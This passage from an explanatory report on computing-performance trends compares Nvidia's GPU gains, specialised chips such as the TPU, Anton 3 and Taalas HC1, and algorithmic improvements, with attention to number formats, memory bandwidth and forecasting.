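Nvidia's own account of its progress is more dramatic. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* recounts a 2018 keynote in which chief executive Jensen Huang announced a "new law" of computing. He said that GPUs had made molecular simulations 25 times faster in five years, compared with a tenfold gain from Moore's law. The tenfold figure requires a doubling every 18 months, whereas doubling every two years gives less than a sixfold gain. The journalist Tekla Perry named the new law Huang's law.

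Later versions of the law were based on peak speeds from specification sheets. In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the second is for 4-bit numbers, half of them zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% a year, against 73% for the fastest trend in their own data. The B200 reaches about 2,250 trillion operations per second on ordinary 16-bit numbers, so the gain at that precision is about 120-fold.

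Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of a similar comparison. The slides for *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) start with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and end with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) updates the comparison to include the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
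|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chips | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

On a logarithmic scale, better transistors account for only 13% of the thousandfold gain. Formats account for 40% and instructions for 37%.

Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers brought a 16-fold gain, although the numbers are only four times shorter. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its circuitry grows roughly with the square of their length. By Dally's figures, multiplying two integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at 32 bits and 0.2 at 8 bits.

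The two columns also show how the sources of progress changed. The B200 is five times as fast as the H100 on this measure. Dally attributes 2× to the move from 8 bits to 4, 2× to using two large pieces of silicon, and 1.2× to better transistors. Neither new instructions nor sparsity added anything.

### How a Tensor Core saves work

An ordinary arithmetic unit does one small step per instruction. Before it can multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, the chip has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, this preparation takes 30 picojoules, about 95% of the energy, and the 16-bit arithmetic takes 1.5.

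A Tensor Core does much more arithmetic for each instruction. The first version, in the V100 of 2017, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third. The result has 16 entries, each the sum of four products, so one step takes 64 multiplications. The unit also reuses its inputs, since the two matrices contain 32 numbers, whereas 64 separate multiplications would need 128. With matrix instructions, preparation falls to about 21% of the energy for 16-bit numbers and 16% for 8-bit ones. Heat limits how much work a chip can do, so the chip can use the saved energy for more arithmetic. In Dally's chart, speed rises from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 125 trillion on the V100.

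In 2020, Nvidia added support for sparsity to its Tensor Cores. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, the Tensor Core skips them and its peak speed doubles. To use this, developers have to remove half the connections in a neural network in exactly this pattern, and the network has to keep working without them.

### Which gains can happen again

The gains from shorter number formats will run out first. Engineers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubles the speed, the remaining gain is 4×, which is less than three years of growth at 62.3% a year. Loss of accuracy may end these gains sooner, because a 4-bit format can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia's researchers make such short numbers usable by storing a separate scale factor for every group of 16 to 64 of them.

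Matrix instructions also have little room left to improve. With them, preparation takes only 16 to 21% of the energy, so removing it completely would allow at most about 1.3 times as much arithmetic for the same energy. Sparsity could double speed again if networks still worked well with three of every four numbers set to zero. Nvidia can keep joining more silicon into one chip, but customers have to pay for that silicon and power it.

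Better transistors are the most repeatable source of improvement, but a slow one. Dally's factors of 2.5 and 3 both amount to a little under 10% a year, whereas doubling every two years would have given a factor of 32 in a decade.

According to Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally is confident the law will continue. In his 2024 slides he expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve energy efficiency by a further 10×. Efficiency had improved 1,250-fold in the previous twelve years, so another 10× would sustain that pace for about four more years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because so much of the progress came from short-term solutions. Judging by the known sources of improvement, their doubt seems better founded than Dally's confidence, but a list of such sources drawn up in 2012 might well have left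 out the Tensor Core.

### Arithmetic and memory drift apart

If the measured trends continued for ten years, 16-bit speed would rise about 127× (1.623^10) and memory bandwidth about 8× (1.226^10). A 127-day job would then take one day if it were limited by arithmetic, like multiplying large matrices, but more than 16 days if it were limited by memory bandwidth, like generating text for a single user. A thousandfold speedup would take about 14 years for the first kind of job and about 34 for the second.

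Some tasks would also go from being limited by arithmetic to being limited by memory. A program had to do 4.5 operations per byte to keep the C870's arithmetic units busy. The B300 requires about 290, and after ten more years the requirement would be about 4,800. A program that does 1,000 operations per byte can use the B300 fully today, but by then memory would limit its speedup to about 26×. A forecaster who had correctly classed the program as limited by arithmetic, and extended the 16-bit trend, would overestimate its speed almost fivefold.

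Smaller formats help with both limits, since memory can deliver twice as many numbers per second when each is half as long. Nvidia can also shift the balance by spending more on memory. In 2016 it introduced stacked memory chips, which raised the best bandwidth in its data-centre range from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Speed still grew faster than bandwidth over the 18 years to the B300, but Rubin, the next generation, has 1.8 times the B300's 16-bit speed and 2.9 times its bandwidth, so it needs only about 180 operations per byte.

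A bandwidth trend can badly mislead forecasters who apply it to the wrong quantity. A 2023 essay in Asterisk calculated that if memory limited AI training, training compute could grow only 3× by 2030 and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The calculation assumed that memory traffic would grow in step with training compute, and it omitted the memory that comes with each additional GPU. The essay did list better memory and more efficient training methods as possible ways to overcome the limit.

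### Why Epoch AI's estimates are lower

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI chips and finds that ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every four. In a later dataset, Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. When it introduced its hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in the raw number of operations at only about 20% a year, counting Tensor Cores and smaller formats separately. Over ten years, 36% a year compounds to 22× and 20% to 6×, compared with 127× from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

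The two groups differ mainly in how they count Tensor Cores. The H100 performs 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, but 495 trillion with Tensor Cores in the TF32 format and about 990 trillion at 16 bits. Epoch AI treats such differences as steps on top of the trend. It finds that Tensor Cores give average gains of about 5× with TF32, 8× with 16-bit numbers and 13× with 8-bit integers, and that the gains from smaller formats equal three to nine years of ordinary progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues put each new kind of unit in the same series as the old one, which makes the trend line steeper. They argue that the two kinds compete for space on the chip, so Nvidia can give up one to get more of the other.

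The groups also studied different chips. Epoch AI's later work covers about 170 devices from many makers, including some that few people use, while Del Sozzo and colleagues included only the chips that most AI developers buy.

The steeper line better describes what buyers received. Epoch AI's approach is safer for forecasting in principle, because it keeps the one-off steps out of the trend, but in practice it doesn't fully exclude them. Its 16-bit series lists the H100 at about 130 trillion operations per second, without Tensor Cores, but the B200 at 2,200 trillion, the same figure as in its Tensor Core series. The 36% therefore probably includes some of the step from Tensor Cores.

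### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

The upward trend in 64-bit performance has reversed. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI doesn't, and Nvidia has used the space on its chips for shorter formats instead. The H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the B200 37 trillion and the B300 only 1.2 trillion.

Programmers can get much of this speed back with the Ozaki scheme, a family of methods that build one precise matrix multiplication out of many imprecise ones. The original version cuts each number into short slices, multiplies every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, it needs 11 slices per number, and so 121 matrix multiplications.

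Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, adapted a newer version that works with remainders. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, one can divide both numbers by 7, 8 and 9 and keep only the remainders:

| | Divided by 7 | Divided by 8 | Divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 17 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Remainder of 23 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
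| Remainder of their product | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The correct answer, 391, is the only number from 0 to 503 that leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4 when divided by 7, 8 and 9. The range ends at 503 because 7 × 8 × 9 is 504. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so the method needs enough divisors to cover products of 106 binary digits. When the chip multiplies 8-bit integers, 14 divisors are enough, and each needs one matrix multiplication. When it multiplies 8-bit floating-point numbers, which hold fewer exact digits, 12 divisors are enough, but each needs three matrix multiplications, for a total of 36.

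The B300 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second. At 121 of these per emulated 64-bit operation, it can perform at most 37 trillion emulated operations per second. The better algorithm needs only 36, which more than triples the limit to 125 trillion, about 100 times the chip's native 64-bit speed.

Real gains are smaller because the conversions take time and memory. For large matrices on the B200, Uchino and colleagues measured 1.3 to 3.9 times the native speed with the integer version and 0.7 to 1.9 times with the floating-point version. For many small matrices, both versions were slower than native arithmetic. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* mentions speedups of up to 13.2× on recent chips. The project aims to find out which input values make emulation require too much computation. The software described in Nvidia's *Unlocking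 Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* inspects the data and switches to the native units when emulation wouldn't help.

The scheme's main drawback is its memory use. Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows takes 27 gigabytes of working space with integers and 55 with floating-point numbers, although the inputs and the result together occupy only about 6.4. Lockwood's *Ozaki scheme* reports that AMD, Nvidia's main rival, is less enthusiastic than Nvidia because memory capacity already limits many scientific programs. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that memory bandwidth will limit emulation when the matrices are small. The scheme also applies only to matrix multiplication, so it does little for the sparse problems that HPCG represents.

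### Rates for a fixed format and bottleneck

Following one number format on one kind of unit gives forecasters a more usable trend. For 16-bit numbers on Tensor Cores, speed rose 18-fold, from 125 trillion operations per second on the V100 in 2017 to 2,250 trillion on the B300 in 2025. That is a little over 40% a year, and Rubin, at 4,000 trillion, keeps pace with that rate. For work that is mostly multiplying large matrices, this rate is a better starting point than 62.3% a year.

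Extending even this rate for a decade would be risky. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon. Each performs about 1,125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 14% more than the single piece in the H100 two years earlier. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16-bit operations.

For work limited by memory, the appropriate trend is bandwidth growth of 22.6% a year, or 29.6% for someone who always buys the fastest chip. This trend doesn't depend on shrinking number formats, but new kinds of memory have caused jumps in it, and a shortage of memory chips could slow it. No single rate fits all 64-bit work, because the rate depends on whether the program can use emulation.

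All these rates are per chip, and chips have become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8%. They had prices for only 68 of the 102 chips and did not adjust these figures for inflation. If these growth rates held for ten years, a fixed budget would buy about 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice as much bandwidth.

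## Chips built for a single task

Nvidia added circuits for one operation, matrix multiplication, to chips that can still run almost any AI model. Some engineers go further and design a whole chip for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Such a chip can do its task hundreds or thousands of times faster than a general-purpose processor. FLOP/s often doesn't reflect this gain, because many of these chips do little or no floating-point arithmetic.

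### Where the speed comes from

Like Nvidia's chips before Tensor Cores, ordinary processors spend most of their energy fetching instructions and data. In an embedded processor, the kind that controls a household appliance, arithmetic uses only 6% of the energy, according to lecture slides from MIT (2023). A chip that did only the arithmetic could do almost 17 times as much with the same energy.

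The designers of a specialised chip know the algorithm in advance. The chip repeats the same steps, so it needs few instructions or none, and fixed wires carry each result to the circuit that uses it next. Small memories beside the arithmetic circuits hold the data, so the chip uses separate memory chips less often. The designers can also limit precision to what the task needs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding 8-bit whole numbers can take a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the chip area needed to add 16-bit floating-point numbers.

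Smaller circuits leave room for more of them. Darwin, a chip design for comparing DNA sequences, completes in one clock cycle a step that takes an Intel processor about 37. It has 4,096 copies of the circuit and keeps them busy 98.5% of the time, so its speedup on this step is

37 × 4,096 × 0.985 ≈ 150,000.

Existing DNA software would have run only four or five times faster with Darwin's circuits. It spent most of its time filtering out unlikely matches before comparing the rest, and memory limits the speed of filtering. The designers changed the algorithm so that it filtered much less and compared 560 times as many candidates, and the result was more than 200 times faster than the old program. Large gains from specialised chips often depend on rewriting the software in this way.

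### Anton and the movement of molecules

D. E. Shaw Research builds supercomputers called Anton that simulate how proteins, drugs and other molecules move. The simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). At 2.5 femtoseconds a step, simulating one microsecond takes 400 million steps.

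The steps of the simulation have to run one after another. Shaw, Adams and colleagues (2021) report in *Anton 3* that a 512-chip machine can simulate over 100 microseconds of the motion of a million atoms per day. With 2.5-femtosecond steps, that leaves about two microseconds of real time for each step. In that time the chips have to calculate the forces and exchange the results. If the exchange alone took ten microseconds, faster arithmetic could not bring the step down to two.

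The chip's designers therefore worked on communication as well as calculation. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes circuits that calculate the force between two nearby atoms, separate circuits for the forces along chemical bonds, programmable cores for the remaining work, and a network that compresses data in a way suited to molecules. The paper's table comparing the three generations of Anton has no row for FLOP/s.

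| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of final design | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Transistors (billions) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 31.8 |
| Units for forces between atoms | 32 | 76 | 528 |
| Top clock speed (GHz) | 0.97 | 1.65 | 2.8 |
| Atoms per chip | 460 | 8,000 | 110,000 |

Anton 3's designers measure its performance in simulated microseconds per day. By that measure, it was more than 100 times faster than any other supercomputer available in 2021. Fugaku led the TOP500 list that year with 442 petaflop/s on Linpack. Someone choosing a machine by FLOP/s would have picked Fugaku, and the same simulation would have taken over 100 times as long. Anton 3 also used about a tenth of the energy per simulated microsecond.

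In exchange, the machine does only molecular simulation. It is still useful enough that the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center runs one and offers it free to biomedical researchers for non-commercial work (Madrid, 2025, *NOW OPEN*).

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that, when combined with a list of transactions and put through a hash function called SHA-256, produces a result below a set target. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that miners can only guess and check. It does this by adding whole numbers and rearranging bits, so a mining chip performs no floating-point operations and its FLOP/s rating is zero.

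Bitcoin miners began with ordinary processors and moved to GPUs, then to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can rewire after manufacture, and finally to chips with fixed SHA-256 circuits. The industry's computing power was growing enormously at that last step, but a forecaster tracking it in FLOP/s would have seen it vanish. By 2018 miners were using electricity at a rate of about 73 terawatt-hours a year, more than Austria.

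*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) measured Bitcoin mining chips by hashes per second per square millimetre. The best did about 600,000 times as well as an AMD Athlon 64, an ordinary processor from the 2000s. Dedicated mining chips improved about 600-fold from the earliest to the best, so the earliest were already about 1,000 times better than the Athlon. Dedicated chips have no other use, and a change to Bitcoin's hash function would make them worthless.

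### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size to run the speech recognition on ordinary processors. Its engineers designed, built and deployed a chip for running neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. It multiplied 8-bit whole numbers in a grid of 256 by 256 units. Each unit did one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at 700 million cycles a second:

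65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second.

Data moved through the grid from unit to unit, so the chip could use a number many times after reading it once. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell processor and one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card, both of which Google used in the same data centres. The last row averages the results over Google's actual mix of neural networks.

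| Per chip | Haswell | K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations per second (trillions) | 1.3 | 2.8 | none |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2.6 | not given | 92 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Speed relative to Haswell | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The TPU would have ranked last if measured in FLOP/s. Counting 8-bit operations works better on average, since it suggests a 35-fold advantage over Haswell. But it was a poor guide to individual networks, where the advantage ranged from 1.2× to 71×.

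Memory explains much of the spread. One network did 200 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of parameters that the chip read. At 34 billion bytes a second, the memory could supply enough parameters for 13.6 trillion operations per second. The TPU reached 12.3 trillion, 13% of its peak. Memory limited four of the six networks that Google tested. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast on average, with no change to its arithmetic hardware.

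When the engineers modelled a larger grid of 512 by 512 arithmetic units, however, average performance fell slightly, even though peak speed was four times higher. One of the networks used matrices of 600 by 600 numbers. The chip's actual grid covers such a matrix in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. The larger grid needs only four steps, with much of the grid idle, but each step takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds.

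The TPU also kept a larger share of its throughput when responses had to be fast, an advantage that peak speed doesn't show. Google wanted answers from one network within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 could handle only 16 requests at a time, which held it to 37% of its highest throughput. The TPU could handle 200 at a time and reached 80% of its own.

The TPU gave up less flexibility than Anton or a mining chip. David Patterson, a co-author of the TPU study, points out in Communications of the ACM that chips like the TPU can run a variety of models. But nearly all training at the time used floating-point numbers, so Google bought GPUs for training.

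### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Memory is an even tighter limit for today's language models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters, which occupy 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every parameter from memory and do about two operations with each. Suppose that a GPU performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and reads 4 terabytes per second from memory. Its arithmetic units could handle about 62,000 tokens per second, but the time needed to read the parameters limits it to 250.

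Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, avoid most of this delay by keeping the parameters in memory on the chip itself. On-chip memory is much faster than separate memory chips but takes up more space for the same amount of data, so Groq's customers have to spread a large model over many chips. Cerebras instead makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, and its manufacturer, TSMC, had to develop a special process to do this. Both designs can load different models.

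Taalas, a company in Toronto, gave up that option by building a model's parameters into the structure of the chip, so that storage and arithmetic are in the same place. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares the speeds of the three companies' hardware on Llama 3.1 8B in early 2026.

| | Tokens per second for one user | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | about 600 | memory capacity per chip |
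| Cerebras | about 2,000 | ordinary chip manufacturing |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | the ability to change models |

Taalas measured its own chip's speed, while the figures for its two rivals come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At two operations per parameter, generating 17,000 tokens a second takes about 270 trillion operations per second. An H100's peak is more than three times as high, so a buyer who compared operations per second would expect it to be faster. GPUs make up some of the difference by serving many users at once, which speed per user doesn't measure.

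The HC1 also gives up some accuracy for speed. It stores parameters in 3 and 6 bits, and Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the model's answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU. He expects 4-bit numbers in the next generation to fix this. Customers can adjust how much text the model considers and fine-tune it with small add-on sets of parameters, but they need a new chip to run a different model. Taalas says that takes two months.

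Model size is a harder limit, because the HC1 is almost as large as an H100 but holds only 8 billion parameters, while leading models have up to a trillion. Taalas reports a speed of 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, on 30 chips, according to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*.

Large chipmakers have invested in these designs. Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology and unveiled a system based on it in March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine the startup's technology with its own GPUs. AMD completed the purchase in November for up to $2.9 billion, according to iXBT's *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), but has not said which products will use the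 technology.

### When a task justifies its own chip

In 2018, designing a specialised chip cost about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology and $30 million with an older one, before anyone could use the first copy. Makers of general-purpose processors spread their design costs over many customers, while makers of specialised chips have to recover them from a single market.

Its buyers also miss out on later improvements to general-purpose processors. If those improve by 48% a year, as they did at the height of Moore's law, they catch up with a chip that was twice as fast in less than two years, and with one that was 100 times as fast in about 12. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, catching up takes 9 years and 60 years. An economic model that combines design costs with these rates gives the number of chips a maker would have to build for specialisation to pay:

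| Speed advantage | Processors improve 48% a year | Processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown in ordinary processors made many more specialised chips worth building. The slowdown may also reinforce itself. As the largest customers switch to their own chips, sales of general-purpose processors bring in less money to improve them, which gives the next group of customers a reason to switch.

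Some users can't switch to specialized chips. Database software does too little calculation for each piece of data it fetches, so a specialized chip would hardly help. A scientist with a rare calculation needs too few chips to justify designing one. Thousands of small users with the same need would struggle to place a joint order, although a cloud company could build the chip and rent it to them. Computing power then grows faster for users with specialized chips than for those without, and no single growth rate describes both groups.

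Specialised AI chips compete with GPUs, which are improving much faster than 8% a year. Bajic says the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the best rival. If GPU memory bandwidth grows at the 22.6% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, GPUs would take about 11 years to close a tenfold gap on work limited by bandwidth. But customers are likely to want a newer model long before then. Bajic concedes the HC1's model was already behind the leading edge when the chip launched.

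Taalas tries to make each new chip cheap. It spent $30 million on the HC1 with a staff of 24. Better tools could lower design costs for everyone. Dally has said that adapting Nvidia's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. If design costs keep falling, the break-even numbers above will fall too.

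### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff wanted to know how much of the progress in specialised chips came from better design and how much from better transistors. They divided one by the other:

return to specialisation = total gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties.

The expected gain is estimated with a model of how much work a chip should be able to do, given its area, transistor size, clock speed and power limit. The model is based on data sheets for 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs. Power matters because a large modern chip can't run all its transistors at once without overheating. In the model, a chip of 800 square millimetres with 5-nanometre transistors could do 1,000 times as much work as a small older chip, but a limit of 800 watts cuts this to about 300 times.

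For mining chips introduced between 2012 and 2016, total performance rose 510-fold and physical potential rose 307-fold. The return to specialisation therefore grew only 1.7-fold, and it did not improve in the last two of those years.

| Task | Total gain in speed | Change in return to specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, fixed chips | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoding, fixed chips | 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
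| Video games, GPUs | 13 to 16× | 1.0 to 1.6× |
| Image recognition (AlexNet), FPGAs | 24× | up to 6× |

The video decoders had a return below 1×, meaning that their speed rose less than the physical model predicted. The fastest was 64 times as fast as the oldest, but it had about 36 times as many transistors, and those transistors were also better. Only image recognition, a young field in which researchers were still finding better algorithms, had a clearly rising return.

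SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives two reasons for the returns from chip specialization to fade. There are only so many ways to lay out a fixed calculation like SHA-256 on a chip, and cryptocurrency miners found just a few one-time improvements. Graphics chips gain speed mainly from more parallel units, which require more transistors. Using 36 times as many transistors well is itself an achievement, so the method arguably gives designers too little credit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff agree that even a constant return takes work, but the dependence on transistors matters more for forecasting.

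They also projected how much faster each kind of chip could get before transistors stopped shrinking, which they expected to happen at 5 nanometres. The projected gains were 1.4 to 2.5× for graphics, 2 to 20× for mining and 3 to 130× for video decoding. The last two ranges are too wide to be very useful, and manufacturers have since reached 3 nanometres.

Anton 3 fits their main finding. It has 16 times as many transistors as Anton 2 and a clock 1.7 times as fast, which together would give a 27-fold gain, but Shaw and colleagues report a speedup of about tenfold. Much of the extra silicon went into simulating more atoms, and 27 overestimates the physical gain because of the power limit. Even so, there is no sign that specialisation brought a second large gain.

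Nvidia's AI chips fit this pattern less well. Dally attributed only 2.5× of a thousandfold gain between 2012 and the H100 to better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method would attribute more to them, because it also counts the increase in transistors per chip. But even if transistors accounted for 25×, smaller number formats, Tensor Cores and sparsity would account for the remaining 40×. These gains came in several steps over a decade.

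### One jump or a separate model for each design

A simple forecasting rule follows from the mining results. A specialised chip brings a single jump in performance, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff call a non-recurring boost, and then improves only as fast as its transistors. A forecaster who applied the rule to mining in 2012, and predicted the transistors correctly, would have been off by a factor of 1.7 after four years. Predicting the transistors would have been hard, because mining chips were catching up with technology that other chips already used. They went from 110-nanometre to 28-nanometre transistors in 15 months, much faster than Moore's law.

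The rule works when the algorithm stays the same, as it does in Bitcoin mining and largely does in molecular simulation. AI researchers, however, kept changing their algorithms as they found that neural networks still work with shorter numbers and missing connections, and each discovery allowed a new kind of circuit. The HC1 goes further by fixing even the model's parameters, which leaves little else to specialise. Its 6-nanometre transistors are older than those in Nvidia's latest chips, so its lead in speed per user comes from its design.

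Another approach is to build a separate scaling model for each kind of chip. The forecaster lists the obstacles that currently hold a chip back, follows the work on removing them, and estimates how much faster the chip would become without them. The obstacles may lie in the design, in manufacturing or in how customers use the chip. Groq is held back partly by the density and cost of on-chip memory, Cerebras by the supply of wafer-sized chips, and GPUs often by low utilisation.

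Google's study of the TPU shows that engineers can model the performance of an existing chip accurately. Their model differed from measurements by 8% on average. It correctly showed that memory was the bottleneck for most of the networks, that better memory would make the chip about three times as fast, and that a larger grid of arithmetic units would be a waste. Someone relying on the trend in peak operations per second would have chosen the larger grid.

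However, a forecast needs a date for the improvement, and the model did not include one. Growth rates are hard to estimate for a single design, since there have been only three generations of Anton and one Taalas chip. Forecasters can more easily estimate growth rates for components that many designs share, such as transistors and on-chip memory, because these have longer records. They also have to judge which designs customers will buy. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models. If she is right, GPU trends should remain a reasonable guide to total AI computing power for the next few years, but a poor guide to how fast a single user can get an answer.

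## Better algorithms for classical computing problems

Much of the Darwin chip's speedup came from a change of algorithm, the step-by-step procedure a computer follows. Computer scientists have measured the gains from better algorithms on classical problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network, for longer than on any other kind. These problems are defined exactly, so researchers can count the steps each algorithm needs.

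### Why a gain has no single value

A simple way to sort a list of n items compares each item with all the others, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces of the list and merges them into larger ones, takes about n log₂ n steps. The saving is

n² ÷ (n log₂ n) = n ÷ log₂ n.

| Items in the list | Simple method (steps) | Merge sort (steps) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100× |
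| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000× |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million× |

A processor that is 100 times as fast sorts both short and long lists about 100 times as fast, but merge sort's advantage over a simpler method depends on the length of the list. On short lists, merge sort may even be slower. If each of its steps took 200 times as long as a step of the simpler method, merge sort would be half as fast for 1,000 items but 250 times as fast for a million.

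Comparisons between algorithms and hardware depend on this choice of size. Engineers use the Poisson equation to calculate, for example, the electric field around a set of charges. On a cubic grid with n points along each side, better methods cut the work from about n^7 steps to n^3, a gain of n^4. At n = 64, that is 2^24, or about 17 million. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) notes that Moore's law brought 24 doublings over an equivalent period, so the two contributions look equal. At n = 128, the gain from algorithms would be 16 times larger, while the gain from hardware would be the same.

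### The record of 113 problem families

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had brought much larger gains than faster processors. Its evidence came from one kind of program, linear solvers. To find out how typical those gains were, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to compile the history of 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem.

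Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it was asymptotically faster, meaning that its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as n increases. Going from n² to n log n counts, but halving the number of steps at every size doesn't. They then chose a value of n and turned the total gain into an average yearly rate:

yearly rate = (steps of the first algorithm ÷ steps of the best)^(1/t) − 1,

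where t is the number of years covered. For comparison they used the speed of processors on a standard benchmark, SPECInt, from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

In the study's best-known result, 30 to 43% of algorithm families improved at least as fast as hardware on problems with a million to a billion items. The median family outpaced hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items.

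Few families are close to the median, however. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one. With 100 items, 2^100 steps would take the fastest supercomputer of 2026 more than 10,000 years, while 100^3 is only a million steps. In 1971, for example, Donald Knuth reduced the problem of arranging a search tree for the fastest average lookup from exponential time to n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n the same year.

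The study ignores constant factors, which could cancel the gains. To check this, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the families and found almost the same gains. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception. The constants in the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented these algorithms.

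The study also counts only asymptotic improvements, so some of the families with "no progress" may have become much faster in practice. It measures running time but not memory use. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) finds that nearly 80% of families have never had an asymptotic improvement in memory use. Better algorithms have therefore reduced the number of operations more than they have relieved the shortage of fast memory.

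### Old programs on new machines

Another way to measure progress is to run real programs. If researchers have kept an old program and an old computer, they can run the old program and a newer one on both the old computer and a new one. Comparing the two programs on the same computer shows how much the software has improved, and comparing the two computers on the same program shows how much the hardware has improved.

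Linear programming has the longest record of this kind. A linear program finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with a fixed supply of labour and materials. The council's 2010 report cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel split this 43-million-fold speedup into 1,000× from faster processors and 43,000× from better algorithms.

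*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) found much smaller gains. It compared solvers from the start of the century with those from 2020 on many problems and averaged the results. It also tested integer programming, which is much harder because some quantities, such as the number of lorries a factory builds, have to be whole numbers.

| | Hardware | Software | Software, per year |
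|---|---|---|---|
| One planning model, 1988 to 2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 104% |
| Linear programs, about 2001 to 2020 | 20× | 9× | 12% |
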